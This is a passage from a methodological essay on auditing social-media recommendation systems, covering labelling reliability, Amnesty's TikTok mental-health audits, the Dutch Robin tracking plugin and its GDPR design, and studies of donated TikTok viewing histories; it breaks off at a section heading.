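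The experts designed the scheme but did not apply most of the labels. Juneja labelled 3,367 products alone, and online workers who had passed a test labelled the other 1,630, with three workers per product. The researchers report that the labels converged for 97.9% of these 1,630 products, meaning that at least two of the three workers agreed. If three people guessed at random among three labels, at least two would agree 78% of the time.

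A fairer measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, subtracts what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters each mark ten videos out of 100 as harmful and agree on 86 of the 100, chance alone would give 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% agreement, so κ = (0.86 − 0.82)/0.18 = 0.22, which is poor. Both raters mark the same video as harmful in only three cases. When harmful content is rare, raters can have high overall agreement but disagree about most of the cases the audit is meant to count.

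A vaccine claim can be checked against medical evidence, but whether a video about depression is harmful depends partly on who watches it. Amnesty International acknowledges that psychologists disagree about people without training discussing mental health online. It used nine categories instead of a yes-or-no label, with advice from psychologists in Nairobi and public health researchers at Harvard. Three reviewers labelled each of 540 videos, and the majority decided. They put 147 videos (27%) in one of the nine categories. The largest category, with 68 videos, was people describing their own anxiety, depression or self-harm without romanticising it. Another 20 videos, just under 4%, glamorised or trivialised these problems or encouraged self-harm or suicide. The share of harmful videos could therefore be reported as 27% or just under 4%, depending on which categories count as harmful.

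Language models can label far more videos than people can, and spare people from watching them. The model that Pecher and colleagues used did well on divisive topics, but self-harm content is harder to label. Its creators use emojis and altered spellings to avoid moderation, and Amnesty found that some of the most extreme videos had no description or hashtags and were linked only by a shared sound. A model that labels videos from their descriptions and transcripts could miss these.

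Running the same model several times also doesn't replace a second rater. If three people each mislabel 5% of videos and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority label is wrong for 0.7% of videos. A model with the same error rate will tend to repeat its mistakes, so the majority of its three labels could still be wrong for nearly 5%.

### How a 5% error can swamp a 3% effect

Suppose 3% of one group's videos are harmful and 6% of another's, and a labeller mislabels 5% of harmful videos and 5% of harmless ones. The measured rates will be 7.7% for the first group (0.03 × 0.95 + 0.97 × 0.05) and 10.4% for the second. The gap shrinks only from 3 percentage points to 2.7, but the first group's measured rate is more than double its true rate, and nearly two-thirds of the videos flagged in it are harmless.

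The comparison between feeds fails when the labeller makes more mistakes in one than in the other. Suppose both feeds are 3% harmful and the labeller catches every harmful video. It wrongly flags 2% of the harmless videos in the control feed, which are mostly about pets and football, but 5% in the other feed, where many sad songs and recovery stories resemble harmful videos. The audit then reports 4.9% harmful videos in the control feed and 7.9% in the other, a false difference of 3 points that would look more certain if the audit collected more videos.

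Amnesty's 2023 figures suggest that error rates do differ between accounts that sought out mental health content and control accounts. Its main measure was whether a video's description contained one of 150 terms. In the hand-labelled sample, the terms flagged only 48% of the videos that reviewers judged potentially harmful, and 11% of the rest. If the terms had misfired as often in the control accounts' feeds, they would have flagged about 11% of those videos too, but in three of the five US control accounts they flagged only 2% to 4%. The false-alarm rate there must have been much lower, but nobody measured it, because the reviewers labelled videos only from the accounts that sought out mental health content. This difference in false-alarm rates could easily produce a gap of 3 points between the two groups, but it cannot explain a gap of 40.

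The remedy is to have people label a random sample from every group, without knowing which group each video came from, and then correct each group's figure:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

For Amnesty's sample this gives (21 − 11)/(48 − 11) = 27%, which matches the reviewers' own figure. The check needs a large sample because the error rates are also estimates. If reviewers examine 100 harmless videos and find five false alarms, the actual false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. Estimating it to within half a percentage point takes roughly 7,300 harmless videos.

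### Raters, children and people at risk

Amnesty automated part of its work to spare researchers prolonged exposure, but its reviewers still made 1,620 separate judgements of the 540 videos. Juneja and Mitra told their online workers that the task was "Amazon product categorization", so that knowing its purpose would not bias the labels. That is defensible for book covers, but people rating videos about self-harm need to know what they will see before they agree, and they need to be able to stop without losing pay. Researchers can instead protect against bias by hiding which account received each video.

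Auditors use test accounts largely to avoid harming real people. Juneja and Mitra chose not to use real people's accounts because clicking on misleading products could distort someone's recommendations long after the study. Amnesty simulated children to avoid exposing real ones to the videos under study. Test accounts can still affect the platform. The 2022 accounts liked the videos under study, which may have helped TikTok spread them, while Amnesty's accounts only rewatched videos, which gave a weaker signal. Juneja and Mitra avoided fake reviews and purchases they would later return, and marked a review as helpful only because votes from accounts without purchases did not raise the public count.

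Simulated accounts cannot show how a feed affects a real child, so for its French study Amnesty International also interviewed three young survivors of depression or self-harm. Researchers first spoke to their parents about the risk of reviving trauma and about psychological support, and obtained consent from both parent and child for anyone under 18. Amnesty also compared its results with the case of Molly Russell, a British 14-year-old who died in 2017. About 13% of the 16,000 Instagram posts she viewed in her last six months reportedly concerned suicide, depression or self-harm, and a coroner found that social media had contributed to her death. Amnesty had earlier cautioned that its categories might not match those behind the 13% figure. Finding the same percentage in another feed is a reason for concern, but that percentage does not measure the risk to another child.

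Researchers who infer illness from real people's feeds will often be wrong, and EU law gives special protection to data that reveals health. Suppose 100 of 1,000 participants have depression, and sad videos fill the feeds of 40% of them and 10% of everyone else. Then 130 people have such feeds, but only 40 of them have depression. TikTok told Amnesty that it does not use sensitive personal data, as EU law defines it, to personalise content. An audit can show that an account which watches sad videos gets more of them, but it cannot settle whether TikTok stores a label such as "depressed". The result for the viewer may be much the same either way.

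The person at risk is sometimes the video's creator. Among the 39 videos about suicide shown to the "loseweight" accounts, six discussed a wish or plan to attempt it, and in one the creator gave a place, date and time. A researcher who sees such a video live may be able to help, but probably not if they first open the recording weeks later. A study that collects this material therefore needs someone to screen it promptly and a written rule, agreed with clinicians, for when to contact emergency services. A stated plan with a time or place should trigger the rule. A feed full of sad videos should not be enough by itself, because most of the people flagged would be well, and a call to a teenager's parents could expose something private. Before they join, participants should learn when researchers would break confidentiality and that nobody is watching their feed around the clock.

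Reporting a video to the platform is not enough. One French mother told Amnesty that she reported videos to TikTok for six months, and that in 90% of cases TikTok replied that they broke no rules.

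## Robin: a browser plugin in a Dutch survey panel

Someone who sleeps badly may search Google for remedies, read a newspaper article about insomnia, compare prices for a supplement and then see an advertisement for it on Facebook. An audit of one platform covers only one of these steps. In 2017, the Amsterdam researchers began using their browser plugin, Robin, to record all of them for the same people.

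Bodo and colleagues had reasons besides the weaknesses of test accounts for observing people instead of algorithms. They pointed out that predicting a system's effects from the system alone requires modelling every possible user in every circumstance. People also move between personalised and ordinary pages, and many reach news sites through search engines and social networks, so a study of personalised news has to record the unpersonalised pages too. Because the platforms would not share their own records, observing a representative sample was the second-best method and perhaps the only one.

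Under this argument, researchers have to surveil readers. To follow a reader from a search to an article to an advertisement, they need more data than any single company that profiles the reader holds. Bodo and colleagues called this an "almost unresolvable paradox". They suggested borrowing the principle of proportionality from public law and choosing the least invasive method that can answer the question. By that standard, a panel (a recruited group of real people observed over time) is hard to justify for any question that test accounts can answer.

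### From the browser to the database

When a participant opened a web page, Robin checked the address against a whitelist of sites the project had approved for recording. Traffic to any other site, such as a bank's, went there directly. Traffic to a whitelisted site passed through a proxy server, a computer the project had placed between the browser and the internet. The proxy decrypted the traffic, copied it and encrypted it again before passing it on. Criminals use the same arrangement to steal passwords in man-in-the-middle attacks.

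Before the project stored the data, filters removed passwords, payment details, private correspondence and information about people who had not agreed to take part, such as participants' Facebook friends.

The copied traffic held three kinds of information: what the browser revealed to the site, including cookies and technical details that can identify a device; what the site sent back, such as news items, search results, advertisements and prices; and what the participant then did, such as liking a post or searching again. A screenshot captures only the second kind. However, the traffic may include posts that the site delivered but the participant never scrolled down to see.

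The filters were the weakest part. The team had to write separate ones for individual sites, and a small change to a site's code could break a filter without warning. Bodo and colleagues acknowledged that they could not guarantee the filters would remove everything unwanted.

The team planned to recruit 1,600 members of the LISS panel for 24 months. LISS is a Dutch survey panel of about 7,000 people in 4,500 households, run by the research institute Centerdata. Statistics Netherlands drew the households at random from the population register instead of relying on volunteers. Panel members regularly answer surveys, so the researchers could connect what a person saw with that person's income, education, health and opinions. Surveys alone would not have been enough, because people misremember or exaggerate their media use. *Automated Tracking Approaches for Studying Online Media Use* (Christner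 and colleagues, 2022) cites several studies that found self-reports and media diaries not completely reliable.

### Who joined and who stayed

Between February and June 2017, 712 panel members agreed to take part, fewer than half the number planned. In a pilot of the consent process, about 50% had agreed, and the rate in the real recruitment was slightly lower. Each later step reduced the number again:

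| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Planned | 1,600 |
| Agreed to take part | 712 |
| Appeared in the news data, July 2017 to March 2018 | 383 |
| Supplied Facebook data, January and February 2018 | 97 |
| Also completed the project's survey | 80 |

The Facebook figures come from Bol, Strycharz and colleagues (2020), in *Vulnerability in a tracked society*. They attribute the fall from 712 to 97 to people who removed the plugin, turned it off or used another browser. But as they say elsewhere, the missing 615 also include anyone who did not visit Facebook in the browser with Robin. A participant who used Facebook only on a phone would be indistinguishable in these figures from one who had dropped out.

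People who leave a study bias its results if they differ from those who stay:

bias = share missing × (average among those who stayed − average among those missing)

The survey data are enough to calculate the bias in average age exactly. Of the 567 participants who completed the survey, 487 (86%) supplied no Facebook data. Their average age was 49.5, compared with 41.7 for the 80 who supplied it, so the bias is 0.86 × (41.7 − 49.5) = −6.7 years. The 80 were also more often women (65%, compared with 49% of the others) and more confident with technology.

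Researchers can correct for known differences by weighting. Suppose 30% of women and 10% of men see posts about health. A sample that is 65% women would give an overall figure of 23%, but counting each sex as half the population gives the correct 20%. This works only if the women who stayed see the same things as the women who left. Nobody can check that with Robin's data, because the plugin recorded nothing about those who left.

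Concern about privacy is the most likely hidden difference between people who took part and people who refused. Bol and colleagues found that participants who supplied Facebook data trusted online companies about as much as those who did not, but both groups had already agreed to let researchers track them. The panel members most worried about tracking had presumably refused months earlier, so the comparison leaves them out.

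Robin was not unusual in losing so many people. Haim (2019), who combined a Facebook plugin with a two-wave survey, reported "severe recruitment difficulties".

The participants who stayed also differed greatly in how much they browsed. In the doctoral thesis *News for you!*, Vermeer (2021) analysed about 1.2 million page addresses from 354 Robin users. Sixty-six frequent news readers, 19% of the group, supplied 87% of the addresses. Vermeer repeated the analysis with only these 66 people and reports that the main results held. This is a weak check on any total that pools the pages, because the same people had already supplied most of the data in the first analysis.

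### Two accounts of how people reach the news

Two studies used Robin to find out how Dutch people get to online news, and they came to nearly opposite conclusions. In *News website, search engine or social media?*, Möller, van de Velde and colleagues tracked 302 users. Of these, 33% mostly went directly to a news site, 32% mostly found news through a search engine, 25% combined the two with a little social media, and 11% relied mainly on social media. They concluded that most news use is incidental, a by-product of looking for something else.

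Of the 8,276 browsing sessions Vermeer counted, 56% started at a news site, 20% at a search engine, 10% on social media and the rest elsewhere. Vermeer concluded that people have a strong tendency to go straight to a news site's homepage.

Both can be right, because one describes people and the other describes visits, which heavy readers dominate. Suppose one person goes directly to a news site 50 times a month, and two others each find news through a search five times. Search is the usual route for two of the three people, but 50 of the 60 visits start at a news site. The two studies also covered somewhat different periods and groups of participants, and they defined a route differently.

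Möller and colleagues found no link between political extremism and any route to news, though people with extreme views might be expected to get more of their news from social media if feeds pull them into filter bubbles. People who distrusted the news media were more likely to get their news through social media, as were people more interested in politics. With 302 users, of whom only about 33 relied mainly on social media, the study could have missed a modest effect of extremism.

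Robin also recorded the Facebook feeds themselves, whereas earlier work had often relied on people's memories of them. In Vermeer's data, 203 participants received 149,123 different Facebook items in eight and a half months. Only 4,195 of these (2.8%) were news. Software trained on hand-labelled articles classified 79% of the news items as entertainment, a category that included sport, culture and human interest, and 10% as politics. There were 407 political news items, or about two per participant for the whole period.

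Robin measures real people's exposure directly, but it does not show that Facebook held back political news. To find that out, researchers would need to compare the items Facebook could have shown each person with those it did show. If participants' friends and the pages they followed posted little about politics, a chronological feed would also have contained little political content.

### Did Facebook target people in poor health?

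Bol and colleagues used the plugin to study which companies and organisations reached which people. Their 97 participants received 5,611 posts in two months, of which 2,814 were public posts from organisations' pages. The researchers sorted these public posts into 20 industries by sender. They used the survey to test whether eight characteristics, including age, gender, education, income and trust in online companies, predicted who saw posts from each industry.

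Men were more likely to see posts from car makers and electronics firms. Women, older people and those who trusted online companies were more likely to see posts about health. In a further test, people who reported poorer health also saw more health posts. Bol and colleagues called the results a first indication of unfair targeting that reinforces stereotypes and creates inequality.

The evidence for these effects is weak. Eight characteristics and 20 industries give 160 estimates, of which about eight would be significant at the 5% level by chance alone, and the study found exactly eight. Two of them, the effects of gender on posts about cars and electronics, were also significant at the 1% level, where chance would produce one or two. It is plausible for other reasons that car advertising differs between men and women, but this study adds little evidence for it.

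The estimates are also very imprecise, because only 77 people had complete data. The odds of seeing a car post were 9.6 times as high for men as for women, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 to 46. If 10% of women saw such a post, the estimate implies that 51% of men did, with a confidence interval from 18% to 84%.

Even a precisely measured difference would not have shown targeting, because the researchers could not tell whether a post appeared because a company had paid for it, the participant followed the company's page, or a friend had shared it. A woman who follows several health pages will see health posts whether or not anyone targets her. Bol and colleagues also point out that companies could have been responding to earlier searches for health information, which older people, women and people in poor health make more often.

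Sorting posts by sender also leaves out what the posts say. Only 62 of the 2,771 classified posts came from the health industry, and the paper's example of one is an item from a popular-science page about a creature that can regenerate its brain and resist cancer. A repeat of the study would need to classify what each post said and record whether it carried a "sponsored" label and whether the participant followed the sender. Joanna Strycharz, the paper's second author, has since turned to data donation to study online advertising, according to *Vulnerability due to online data collection* (2024), an article from the Amsterdam School of Communication Research (ASCoR).

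None of these studies isolates personalisation, because Robin had no control accounts. In principle, the proxy could have provided a control by requesting the same page for a fresh browser at the same moment, as Hannák and colleagues did with Google. That would work for search results or shop prices, but not for a Facebook feed, which exists only for the person logged in.

### How data-protection law shaped the design

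EU data-protection law covers any information about a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. The law still applies to a study that replaces participants' names with numbers if someone can connect the numbers to the people. When the team designed Robin, a 1995 directive set the rules. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced it on 25 May 2018, about ten weeks after the last data in Vermeer's study, so it applied to any later storage and analysis of personal data from the project.

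The team used the whitelist to follow the principle of data minimisation, which limits researchers to the data they need for their purpose. To add a site, a researcher filled in a form explaining which research question it would help answer and whether its pages contained private messages, financial details, other people's data or signs of health or political beliefs. The form for political parties' websites listed three reasons for including them, one of which was to find out whether parties show different voters different pages. The team also had to filter out other people's data in the comment sections.

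The whitelist protected participants from unlimited recording and made clear what they were consenting to. But the team had to guess in advance which sites would matter, and any change might have required asking all participants for consent again. Bodo and colleagues expected the whitelist to harm research on commerce more than research on politics, because advertisers follow people from site to site. If a participant looked at running shoes in a small online shop that was not on the whitelist and then saw an advertisement for them on Facebook, Robin would record the advertisement but not the visit that led to it.

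The GDPR's storage limitation principle forbids keeping data in identifiable form for longer than necessary. Scientists have good reasons to keep data indefinitely, since others may doubt their results or think of new questions. The team decided to delete the unprocessed personal data five years after the project's last publication, so every new paper postpones the deletion. The GDPR allows longer storage for research if researchers use safeguards such as replacing names with codes.

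Purpose limitation requires researchers to say in advance what they will use data for, which is difficult for a project meant to serve many studies over several years. The team defined Robin's purpose as "research into the effects of personalized communication". According to the GDPR's preamble, people should be able to consent to areas of research, because scientists often cannot specify every purpose when they collect data. Wording like Robin's is therefore easier to defend now than it was in 2017.

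Web traffic can include sensitive information. Visits to a party's site suggest political opinions, and searches for symptoms suggest illness. The law forbids processing these special categories of data unless an exception applies. The 1995 directive had no exception for research, so the team needed each participant's explicit consent. A separate EU law, the ePrivacy Directive, requires consent for software that reads information from a person's device. Agreement hidden in the small print does not count as consent, and neither does failing to opt out.

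The GDPR's research exception for special categories of data depends on EU or national law. Dutch law lets researchers do without explicit consent only if asking for it would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. A panel that contacts its members every month could hardly argue that, so a Dutch successor to Robin would still have to ask for explicit consent. Bodo and colleagues had been cautious about whether recording someone's visits to sites that relate to special categories counts as processing such data. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that it can, in a dispute between Meta and Germany's competition authority. Under the GDPR, participants must also be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it, and researchers who process sensitive data on a large scale must assess the risks before they start.

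The data needed more security than universities usually provide, so the team stored it with SURF, which runs computing services for Dutch universities and already handled medical and genetic data. SURF's servers were in the EU, which mattered because the Court of Justice had struck down the main arrangement for sending personal data to the United States. Researchers could not open the database directly. As Vermeer describes, they ran their analyses through a purpose-built program on a second secured server, so that sensitive data never left that server.

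The project also set up a privacy committee with equal numbers of members from Centerdata and the university, and one outsider. The committee could veto the consent form, the categories of site on the whitelist and the plans for handling the data. The panel's managers had good reason to want this power over the researchers, because if the study frightened members into leaving LISS, every other project that used the panel would suffer. Centerdata also insisted on removing home and email addresses that the law would have allowed the team to keep.

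### Openness against privacy

The Dutch code of conduct for scientists required researchers to keep raw data for at least five years and to share it with other scientists on request. Data-protection law prevented the team from publishing participants' data without consent, because anyone can use "open data" for any purpose. The researchers could publish regression tables and other aggregates, but outsiders can check only part of the work from these. For example, a reader can count the 160 estimates behind Bol and colleagues' results but cannot check whether the 62 health posts were about health.

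Bodo and colleagues proposed that an ethics committee act as an intermediary. A reviewer who doubts a result would ask the committee, which would pass on only the data needed to check it. This protects participants, but it makes checking slow and unlikely unless someone already doubts the result.

A more recent ruling may make sharing easier. In September 2025 the Court of Justice accepted that coded data need not be personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. But browsing records will often still be personal data, because a web address can contain a username and a person's combination of local news, employer and hobby sites may be unique.

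### What participants know, and how they behave

Explaining tracking more clearly may lead more people to refuse, especially those who care most about privacy. Centerdata thought the team's first consent form was too long and complicated. The researchers worked with a designer to rewrite it without leaving anything out, and tried other formats such as video, which took far more time than they had planned. Centerdata says new LISS members already agree twice to join the panel, in the recruitment interview and again by ticking a box. Its *Declaration of consent LISS panel participation* (2023) covers the answers they give in questionnaires, but Robin's tracking was much more intrusive than a questionnaire.

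Ethics and measurement also conflict after people have agreed to take part, because participants should always know when someone is recording them but behave most naturally when they forget. Möller and colleagues warn that tracking may have led their participants to behave in more socially desirable ways, such as reading more serious news.

Participants could also turn Robin off or use their browser's private mode at any time. This choice is essential for consent, but the missing hours are probably not random. Someone worried about a lump or a debt has more reason to switch the plugin off than someone checking the weather, so a study of health information probably loses some of its most important searches. Researchers can look for some of these effects in the data. If participants read more political news in their first fortnight than later, awareness of being watched probably raised the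 early figures. If recording often stops just after a visit to a health site, the health figures are probably too low.

### Recording everything except a blocked list

A later German project used a block list instead of a whitelist. Its plugin recorded every site except those on the list, which covered pornography, banking and illegal content. Stier reports that around the 2021 federal election it recorded 8.4 million page visits by 739 people in three months, only 1.2% of them to news. *Improving the Quality of Individual-Level Web Tracking (2025)* presents the tool as suited to studying "long-tail" consumption, meaning visits to the many sites that few people use and that a whitelist would miss.

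A block list would let the plugin record a sensitive site that nobody thought to exclude, such as a hospital's patient portal, whereas a whitelist would not. Researchers who use a block list therefore have more to explain under the principle of data minimisation. The German project was stricter than Robin in one respect, since it collected only public posts on Facebook.

That choice also changes the results. News made up 18.5% of the 370,466 public posts that the German participants saw, compared with 2.8% of the Facebook items in Vermeer's study. These shares are not directly comparable, because the German data come from an election period and leave out friends' private posts, which makes the total smaller and the share of news larger.

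The project also recruited differently, taking a quota sample from an online access panel, a pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys. Researchers fill a quota sample by accepting people until it matches the population on chosen characteristics such as age and sex. This can deliver the planned number of participants, but everyone in the pool volunteered for it, and nobody knows how they differ from people who would never volunteer. Robin began with a random sample but lost most of it, so neither study ended with a random sample of the public. However, Robin's researchers had survey answers from many of the people they lost, so they could measure some of the resulting bias.

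Bodo and colleagues had hoped for permanent national panels that would do for the internet what Nielsen does for television. GESIS, a German social-science institute, now offers something close to this. Its plugin grew out of the same project as the one used in 2021. It saves a snapshot of each page as the participant saw it, and researchers can link these records to an established panel's survey answers. The plugin still works only on desktops and laptops.

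### Phones

Bodo and colleagues described the lack of mobile data as their most important limitation. In 2017 it was serious but not disqualifying, because 52% of people in the Netherlands got online news on a computer and 49% on a smartphone, according to figures cited by Vermeer. The lack of mobile data matters more for services that people use mainly through an app, such as TikTok.

No plugin can record activity in every app on a phone, because phone operating systems keep apps apart to protect users' data. A proxy could in theory record a phone's traffic if participants changed the phone's settings. But a proxy can read encrypted traffic only if the app accepts the proxy's certificate, a digital credential used to verify a site's identity, and many apps accept only their own company's certificates. In that case, researchers could tell that a phone had contacted TikTok, but not which videos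 it received.

Northeastern University's National Internet Observatory, in the United States, asks volunteers to install a browser extension, a phone app or both, and to answer surveys. Like Robin's team, it extracts data for selected services and gives approved researchers access under controlled conditions. The app lets it collect data from phones while keeping a whitelist, but each service still needs software that can interpret its screens and keep working when the company changes them.

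Screen recording avoids that dependence. In Stanford University's Screenomics project, software on participants' Android phones took a screenshot every five seconds while the screen was on. This records exposure in any app, but not the data the phone sent to the company behind the app.

Taking a screenshot every five seconds also overrepresents items that people keep on screen for longer. An item that stays on screen for t seconds, where t is less than five, appears in a screenshot with probability t/5. Suppose a feed contains 100 political posts that a user skips after one second and 100 sports posts that they read for four. The screenshots would capture about 20 of the political posts and 80 of the sports posts, so the feed would appear to be 80% sport. The method measures time spent well, but researchers who want to know what the system selected have to correct for this bias.

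Screenshots pose a larger privacy problem than Robin does. Four hours of use a day produces 2,880 of them, and they can contain messages, photographs, bank balances and the words of friends who never agreed to take part. Researchers can exclude particular apps, but a message may still appear as a notification over another app. They need software to read the images, partly because there are too many for people to look at and partly because people should not have to.

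The LISS panel has moved towards asking members for records that companies already hold, including phone activity. A LISS panel (2026) presentation describes a project that uses donated WhatsApp data to study communication patterns. It also reports that 70% to 80% of members answer the monthly surveys. Far fewer kept Robin running, and members who promise to share data may not do so either. Kompier, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *From willingness to usable energy data*, tested this with 2,600 LISS members and records of household energy use. They randomly offered members €5, €10 or €15, and counted separately how many were willing to donate, how many did, and how many gave data that researchers could use.

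## TikTok viewing histories donated by users

Plugins cannot record what people watch in the TikTok app on a phone, but TikTok logs what each user watches, and Europeans have a legal right to a copy of their data. In data donation, participants request their records from a platform and pass them to researchers. Most of the records date from before the donors had heard of the study, so it cannot have affected their behaviour during that time.

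### From request to donation

Under Article 15 of the GDPR (the right of access), a company must give people who ask a copy of the personal data it processes about them, normally within a month. It must also tell them why it uses the data, who receives it and how long the company keeps it. Article 20 (the right to data portability) lets people move their data between services. Large platforms answer requests with a downloadable file, which TikTok takes a few days to prepare. They also offer these files outside the EU, including in the United States and Brazil.

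The file holds far more than a study of feeds needs. TikTok's includes private messages, a phone number and the internet address of each login. Boeschoten, de Schipper and colleagues built an open-source tool that keeps the surplus on the participant's own device, and describe it in *Port* (2023). A donation takes four steps:

1. The participant requests the file from the platform and downloads it.
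2. They select the file on the study's web page. A script written by the researchers runs inside the participant's browser and extracts only the fields the study needs.
3. The page shows the extracted rows in a table, and the participant can delete any of them.
4. The participant clicks "Yes, donate" or "No". Only after a yes does the browser send the remaining rows to the researchers.

With the data donation tool Port, researchers can see whether a donor deleted rows, but not which ones. A study of health videos should therefore report how many donors deleted something, since people are most likely to remove videos they find embarrassing.

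The script can also protect people who never agreed to take part. For a WhatsApp group chat, the participant picks their own name from a list and the script replaces everyone else's with a label. However, if a platform rearranges its files, the extraction can fail until someone rewrites the code, which is why Boeschoten and colleagues list a reasonably standard file format among the conditions for donation.

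### What 347 donors watched

For *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations*, Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues (2023) used their own donation tool to collect 347 viewing histories in early 2022. The histories covered 9.2 million views of 4.9 million different videos. Donors received $5 for their viewing history, $1 for most other fields and $4 for a survey.

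TikTok's file gives only the web address and start time of each video viewed. The researchers looked up each video's length and description online, then estimated viewing time from the gap between one start and the next. If a 30-second video starts at 20:00:00 and the next one at 20:00:12, the donor watched an estimated 40% of the first. The researchers treated any gap longer than 105 seconds as a break, so the last video before a break has no estimate.

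Donors watched 45% of videos to the end. They averaged 107 videos on their first day and more than 200 a day after 80 days, but the share they finished barely changed. Only about 10% of the videos came from accounts they already followed, and that share stayed flat while the average number of followed accounts grew from 40 to 350. Zannettou and colleagues suggest that TikTok's algorithm prioritises time on the app and likes over choosing videos that people will finish.

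The growth in viewing is less certain than it looks. The researchers accepted only histories spanning at least three months, so people who gave up TikTok sooner are missing. Viewing also grew among the 26% of donors who were active for all 120 days examined, so a change in who was in the sample can't explain the growth, but this group is selected even more strongly for persistence. The average donor already followed 40 accounts on "day one", which suggests that some donors' files began after they joined.

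### How much of a feed earlier behaviour explains

Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, examined the first 1,000 videos of 220 of these donors to see which could be explained by something the donor had done before. They called the explained videos "exploitation" of known interests and the others "exploration".

A video counted as explained if it met any of seven conditions, such as sharing a hashtag with one of the previous 50 videos that the donor had liked or watched to the end, or coming from a creator the donor already followed. The researchers ignored hashtags such as #fyp, which creators attach to almost anything.

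Some videos will meet a condition by chance. To measure how many, the researchers shuffled the videos among donors, so that, for example, position 7 in one person's sequence held a video from position 7 in someone else's. The invented example below uses simplified rules, under which a video is explained if its topic matches that of an earlier video the viewer liked or finished, or if the viewer already follows its creator.

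| Position | Ruth's feed | Explained? | Shuffled feed | Explained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sleep, finished | No | Football, finished | No |
| 2 | Football, skipped | No | Make-up, skipped | No |
| 3 | Sleep, liked | Yes | Sleep, liked | No |
| 4 | Cooking, finished | No | News, skipped | No |
| 5 | Cats, skipped | No | Football, skipped | Yes |
| 6 | Sleep, skipped | Yes | Cars, finished | No |
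| 7 | Cooking, liked; Ruth follows the creator | Yes | Travel, skipped | No |
| 8 | Travel, skipped | No | Cooking, finished | No |
| 9 | Gardening, from the creator she follows | Yes | Sleep, skipped | Yes |
| 10 | Sleep, finished | Yes | Music, skipped | No |

Earlier behaviour explains 50% of the videos in Ruth's feed and 20% of those in the shuffled feed. If p is the personalised share of her feed, then p + 0.2 × (1 − p) = 0.5, so p = 37.5%. Subtracting 20% from 50% gives 30%, which is slightly too low because chance can only explain videos that were not personalised.

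The example's percentages are close to the real averages. Behaviour explained a little over 50% of the donors' videos and 20% of the shuffled ones. It explained 31% for five test accounts that skipped, liked and followed according to fixed probabilities. Vombatkere and colleagues concluded that TikTok personalised between 30% and 50% of the videos.

The true share could lie outside that range because the calculation above assumes that the seven conditions catch every personalised video. TikTok may match people on things that hashtags do not capture, such as a song or a style of editing. If the conditions catch only 70% of personalised videos, the same data imply a share of (50 − 20)/(70 − 20) = 60%. The researchers acknowledge that their method may give only a lower bound.

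The shuffled baseline could push the estimate the other way. About half the donors lived in Africa and a third in North or Central America, and their histories began at different times. Two consecutive videos in a real feed may share a hashtag because they are in the same language or are both about Christmas, and shuffling removes those matches too. Swapping videos only among donors in the same country and the same week would give a fairer baseline.

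The study's other conclusion, that liking and following drive personalisation most, is partly a result of the method. The quarter of donors with the most explained videos liked 14% of what they saw, compared with 3% for the quarter with the fewest. But a like can make a later video count as explained, so people who like more videos will tend to score higher even if TikTok ignores likes. When *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* applied the measure to test accounts, the shares of explained videos were towards the lower end of the range, and much lower for accounts that followed creators.

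### How many skips undo one view

*The Washington Post* used donated histories to study how easily people can get rid of a topic. Its analysis, republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *TikTok's mental health 'rabbit hole'?* (2025), covered nearly 900 American users. For each video a donor was shown, the newspaper compared the number of videos on a topic among the previous 50 with the number among the next 50. It then averaged the change separately for videos that donors watched almost to the end and videos they skipped.

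It took 1.3 skips to undo the effect of watching one video about cats or politics, but 2.2 for one about mental health. For example, if finishing a video on ADHD added 1.1 mental health videos to the next 50, each skip would remove only 0.5. TikTok called the method incomplete and said it did not reflect how its recommendations work.

The result fits the complaints of users who told the newspaper they could not clear such videos from their feeds, but a before-and-after comparison cannot isolate the algorithm's effect. Someone who finishes an ADHD video may then search for more, and the history doesn't separate the videos they searched for from those TikTok chose. iPhone in Canada's *Study Reveals TikTok Algorithm Fuels Compulsive Viewing* (2025) reports that TikTok's files also omit taps on "Not Interested", so a donor who used that button looks the same as one who scrolled on. Kaplan and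 colleagues' copied accounts avoid both problems, and the same design could test whether mental health videos take more skips to clear.

### Who donates

Yang, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces*, surveyed 1,590 TikTok users and then offered each of them between $5 and $16 to donate their viewing history. Only 187 took part, and 107 of them (7% of those invited) supplied a history that met the researchers' standards, which included at least 90 days of viewing. Some people probably dropped out because they had to wait for TikTok's file and remember to return to the task several days later.

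At least 95% of Zannettou and colleagues' donors shared each optional field, including their searches. As with Robin, the people most worried about privacy had presumably left before reaching the donation page.

Payment also changes who takes part. Zannettou and colleagues aimed their advertisements at Americans, but 52% of the donors came from Africa, probably because the money was worth more there. Some people also tried to collect the payment twice. The researchers compared every pair of histories using Jaccard overlap and found 31 duplicates or near-duplicates submitted under different email addresses.

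### Checking the files against independent records

Researchers can check the data file a platform provides by running accounts and recording everything those accounts do. Karnam, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer*, did this on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram in late 2024. On each platform, an automated account watched 20 to 25 short videos in each of nearly 30 sessions while software logged the browser's traffic. They then requested the account's data and compared it with the logs.

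TikTok's file contained every view and every like, and YouTube's contained 99.5% of the activity. Instagram's listed everything from the home feed but none of the watched reels (short videos in a separate feed).

Other checks found gaps in TikTok's files. The files for Amnesty International's copied accounts were missing 10% to 15% of views, and the TikTok reproduction study found that most of its accounts' records lacked likes and follows. The results may differ because Karnam and colleagues' account watched every video for at least 15 seconds, so their test did not cover videos that people flick past. Zannettou and colleagues' donors left 24% of videos before watching a fifth of their length.

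Completeness also varies between people and over time. Among users who had been on TikTok for at least 450 days, some received about 180 days of history and others about 455, even within the same country. All 347 of the earlier donors' files lacked likes for the same two months. On a chart of likes over time, this gap would look as if the donors had stopped liking videos.

### Deleted videos and missing reasons

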